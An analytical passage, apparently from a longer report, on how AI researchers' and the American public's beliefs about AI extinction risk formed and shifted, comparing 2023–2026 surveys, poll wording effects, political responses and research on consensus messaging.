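Arguments still mattered a great deal, because people relied on them to interpret the new capabilities. Hinton had believed since at least 2015 that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, so a better chatbot worried him. Andrew Ng was reassured by the same chatbot because it understood what people wanted. Impressive new models can therefore persuade people whose only doubt is about timing. They will do much less to persuade people who think capable machines would be safe, who need evidence about how such machines behave.

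The influence of colleagues is harder to trace, since few people like to say that they changed their minds because a friend did. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to be swayed if people like themselves changed their minds, and one lowered an estimate partly because leading figures had signed a public statement. Some people also give weight to a group's track record. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew in 2015 that some effective altruists feared AI, but he thought of their movement as mainly about global health and animals. The title of his later essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*, gives his reason for listening now. He also works for a funder that supports AI safety, so he has had many colleagues who worry about AI.

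Many of the people who joined the wave of warnings in September 2026 may have been worried already. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* described it as the moment when "everyone is actually saying the thing, out loud". In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start to speak, even if their own view hasn't changed. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recorded a video warning that month and said that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct". He was explaining why he spoke, and nothing in that remark suggests that he had only just become worried.

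### The people nobody interviewed

Famous cases can show that researchers sometimes change their minds and what reasons they give, but not which way researchers in general are moving. A Turing Award winner who becomes frightened of his own invention is more likely to make the news than one who reads the same arguments and is unmoved, and someone who stops worrying may never mention it. If 100 researchers became alarmed in a given year and 100 became reassured, but journalists reported on 50 of the first group and five of the second, readers would see ten times as many researchers becoming alarmed as becoming reassured.

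Hinton and Bengio became the most prominent converts to concern about extinction risk in 2023, but the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. Different people answered each time, so the fall doesn't prove that anyone became less worried, but it does count against the idea that researchers in general were following the two men.

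The reasons people give may also be incomplete. Hinton can report which facts impressed him, but he can't know whether he would have changed his mind in 2023 without GPT-4, or without colleagues who were already alarmed. In a fair study, investigators would pick researchers before anyone knew who would change their mind, ask them the same precise question every few months, and record what they had read, seen and discussed in between. The Forecasting Research Institute could do part of this by adding a regular question about extinction to its monthly panel.

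## What does the public believe, and does it follow the experts?

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. This included 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet POLITICO over three days starting on 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

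Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The headline exaggerates, since people who call a risk moderate may not be terrified of it.

### From 27% to 73%

Other pollsters asked about much the same fear in different words. The lowest figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The highest is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The blog post SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and the Taiwanese report 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) covers a poll by Reuters and Ipsos.

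| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| POLITICO/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
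| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October 2026 | Registered voters | Worry that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |

Whether belief appears to have risen or fallen between the first and third rows depends on whether POLITICO's "moderate" answers count. The figure rises from 53% to 63% in eleven months if they are included, but falls 16 points to 37% if they are not. SmarterArticles treats the increase as a trend, writing that after the September warnings "the belief rose on cue".

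Neither comparison works, because an unlikely event can still be a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, the median answer AI researchers gave to one of the AI Impacts questions, could honestly call that a moderate risk and also say that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. Pollsters would have counted that person among the unworried in October 2025 and the worried in September 2026, even though the person's opinion hadn't changed.

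The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both polls were about likelihood. One sampled all adults and the other registered voters. "Destroy humanity" can also suggest the ruin of civilization, whereas extinction means that nobody survives. These differences might explain some of the gap, but a belief can't be very firm if the share of people who hold it halves when the wording changes this much.

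None of the five questions set a deadline or, as far as the published results show, asked for a percentage. Rethink Priorities (2023) did set deadlines, asking 2,444 adults in April 2023 separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median answer was 35%. AI-driven extinction would count as such an event, so at least half of that sample, if they were consistent, would put its probability by 2050 at 35% or less.

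### Slow down, but until when?

Most Americans also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording of five polls.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the US is adopting AI "too quickly", "too slowly" or at a suitable speed | 59% too quickly |
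| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
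| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac interviews took place about a week apart, yet 55% wanted to stop or slow down in the CBS poll and 77% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for slowing down and a point at which the slowdown would end, while CBS's included neither. Adding a condition can have a similar effect in questions about harm. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", which makes the statement easy to agree with.

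Support for a ban depends even more on the alternative offered. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63% chose banning more powerful AI over not regulating it, but only 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards. The institute campaigns for regulation, but it published both results, which show that quoting the 63% alone would be misleading.

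Foreign competition divides people too. In the POLITICO poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes POLITICO's finding that the same respondents were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries.

### What has changed, and when

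Pollsters have to repeat a question word for word to find a trend, and Quinnipiac has done so with a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that it had risen to 55% by March 2026. In late September it was 53%. The increase came months before Coxon's posts, and there was no visible further increase after them.

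Other repeated survey questions suggest that the public grew more worried about AI before September, though not steadily. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026, but it had already reached 52% in August 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

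These questions are about jobs and daily life, so they can't show whether more people came to expect extinction. Large majorities agreed with loosely worded statements of the danger long before the latest warnings. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 76% of voters said AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require two polls with identical wording, one from before 8 September 2026 and one from after.

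### The public and the experts, asked the same thing

Pew asked AI experts and the public the same questions in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Its experts were 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and its public sample was 5,410 adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

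In a comparison Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's employees are not typical experts, because people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work there.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public how likely a deadly or costly AI-driven event is, and the median answer was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Yet ordinary Americans expect less good from AI in general than experts do, even though they also expect it to become less powerful. Someone who thinks AI will take her job and fill the internet with junk can be much gloomier than a researcher without believing that AI will ever be able to outwit governments.

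None of these comparisons was about extinction. The closest thing to a shared question is the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities asked US adults about its exact wording within days of publication, and 70% of voters agreed with it in a poll for the AI Policy Institute that year. The experts signed the statement instead of being polled on it, so there is no expert percentage to compare with the 70%.

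In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people call a 5% chance of catastrophe a moderate risk, that share is close to the 63% in the POLITICO poll. If the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was likely meant a chance above 50%, they are far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. The comparison is rough because the pollsters didn't ask what people meant by "moderate" or "likely".

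Even perfect agreement between the public and the experts would not be independent evidence of the danger, because most people know about it only from what experts and journalists have told them. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), warned against treating majority opinion as a good guide to reality on this issue. He took the POLITICO figures as a sign of how deeply Americans dislike AI, which is a more defensible use of them.

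### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI, so their answers don't represent the rest of the world. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a share that only Italians matched. The median across the countries was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%. South Koreans have plenty of experience with advanced technology, so familiarity alone doesn't produce alarm.

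Pew again asked about daily life. In the Zurich distraction experiments, Britons answered questions about existential harm, but their ratings on a scale can't show how many of them expect extinction.

### Honest but not trusted

About half the people in the POLITICO poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Andrew Ng's suspicion of the companies is therefore a minority view, but tens of millions of Americans share it.

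Trust in the messengers doesn't explain why people believe the warnings. Quinnipiac found two weeks later that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, at least about a quarter of adults think these leaders are sincere but don't trust them. These views are compatible, since someone can sincerely fear AI and still be the wrong person to control it.

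When they have to choose, most Americans agree with Ng that deliberate misuse of AI is a more serious concern than AI that acts on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Many worry about both when they don't have to choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

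### A hoax and a ban

President Trump dismissed the warnings almost at once. According to SmarterArticles, a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned instead about failing to win the AI race. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things he said wouldn't happen, and soon afterward he called the fear of extinction a hoax.

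Trump made two separate claims, that the danger isn't real and that the United States must stay ahead of China. The second is more serious, because even someone who thinks the risk is real could see it as a reason to keep going. That argument fails if the race itself makes a disaster likely, as many of the worried researchers believe. Trump could ignore that possibility because he had already rejected the danger.

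At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI, with penalties modeled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. They announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, although it looked like a response to the resignation at Anthropic when they formally unveiled it on 23 September.

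The division doesn't neatly follow party lines. Steve Bannon, on the populist right, also wants the government to act. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported stricter regulation. It also reports that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

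Democrats attacked the administration over this in the midterm campaign, but it is not clear that they gained much. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Congress still hadn't passed a law regulating AI when the campaign entered its last month. Trump had announced that several large developers would follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements were voluntary and set out no consequences for breaking them.

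Geoffrey Hinton told Ng in 2023 that if researchers held very different opinions, politicians could pick whichever suited them. In September 2026, Trump didn't need to pick an expert, because his stated reasons were about China and his opponents' motives. Closer agreement among researchers on a probability would not obviously have answered those reasons.

### Two percent

Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported just before the midterms that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But voters who oppose it may not base their vote on it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

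In the poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) ranked AI that highly, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on how important people considered it. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, so they were presumably concerned about jobs, data centers or something else.

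AI seems much more important to the public when pollsters ask people to rate it by itself than when they ask for people's top two issues, because people can rate any number of issues as very important. In a CNN poll on 16–17 September, 64% of registered voters said that AI and data centers would be very important in the midterms, according to *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려*, a South Korean report (김, 2026).

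As further evidence, SmarterArticles cites the turnout at a protest on 28 February 2026, when about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organizers called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The blog also notes that AI was not among the 16 worries Gallup listed in its March survey of Americans, but this is weak evidence because respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list.

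Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Daily use is poor evidence that the worry is fake, because one person who gives up chatbots loses a useful tool without measurably changing the risk of extinction.

### Why so few people act

Many of the answers are probably shallow. People who have never thought about extinction from AI will still pick an answer when a pollster offers them a list, and an alarming news story can easily change which one. This explains why the results depend so much on the wording, why the belief barely affects priorities, and why 17% told POLITICO that the end of humanity was almost certain. That would be about 45 million American adults, and if one in a thousand had joined a protest, the crowd would have been 150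 times the size of the one in London.

The second explanation is that people feel powerless. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned the robots in *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) similarly found fatalism among Americans aged 18 to 34. People who distrust both the companies and the political parties have nobody obvious to turn to.

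Feeling powerless explains the lack of protests better than it explains why only 6% name AI as a top issue, though. People can name an issue to a pollster without effort or any hope of influencing it, as they often do with inflation.

How far off people think the danger is may matter more. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone in two hundred years has little reason to rank it above this month's rent, and none of the autumn polls included a question about timing. Jain and his colleagues at The Argument argue that the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see the effects in their own lives. Their poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make people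 care.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the risk seriously, said that AI is an important consideration but is not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern, according to 蕃新聞.

### Would a consensus change anyone's mind?

The remaining explanation is that people hear Hinton say one thing and Ng another, and reasonably put off making up their minds. Research on climate change makes this plausible. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call perceived scientific agreement a "gateway belief", which is supposed to work like this:

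1. People learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.
2. They raise their own estimate of how many scientists agree.
3. They become more confident that the problem is real, and more worried about it.
4. They become more willing to support action.

In a 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, van der Linden's team found that people who read about the 97% agreement among climate scientists raised their estimates of it by about 13 percentage points on average. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported testing the same message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected estimates of the agreement substantially, but increased belief in climate change and worry about it only slightly, and did not directly increase support for public action.

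Disagreement can have the opposite effect. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that hearing about even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. By that standard, the large disagreement about AI ought to lower public support a good deal.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on extinction risk from AI. The Zurich team varied the topic of the headlines, not how many experts agreed. The climate results may not apply to AI, because the climate message reported a real consensus and corrected a mistaken belief, whereas most people who think AI experts disagree are right.

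Researchers could still run the experiment without deceiving anyone, because several true statements give different impressions of expert opinion. One group could read that 58% of AI researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A second could read that only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most, and a third that Hinton and Ng, both leading figures in the field, flatly disagree. A control group would read nothing. All four groups would then estimate the probability of extinction by a fixed date and rank AI against other problems. If their answers barely differed, the public's fear would not depend much on what people think experts believe, and a consensus among researchers would do little to raise or reduce it.
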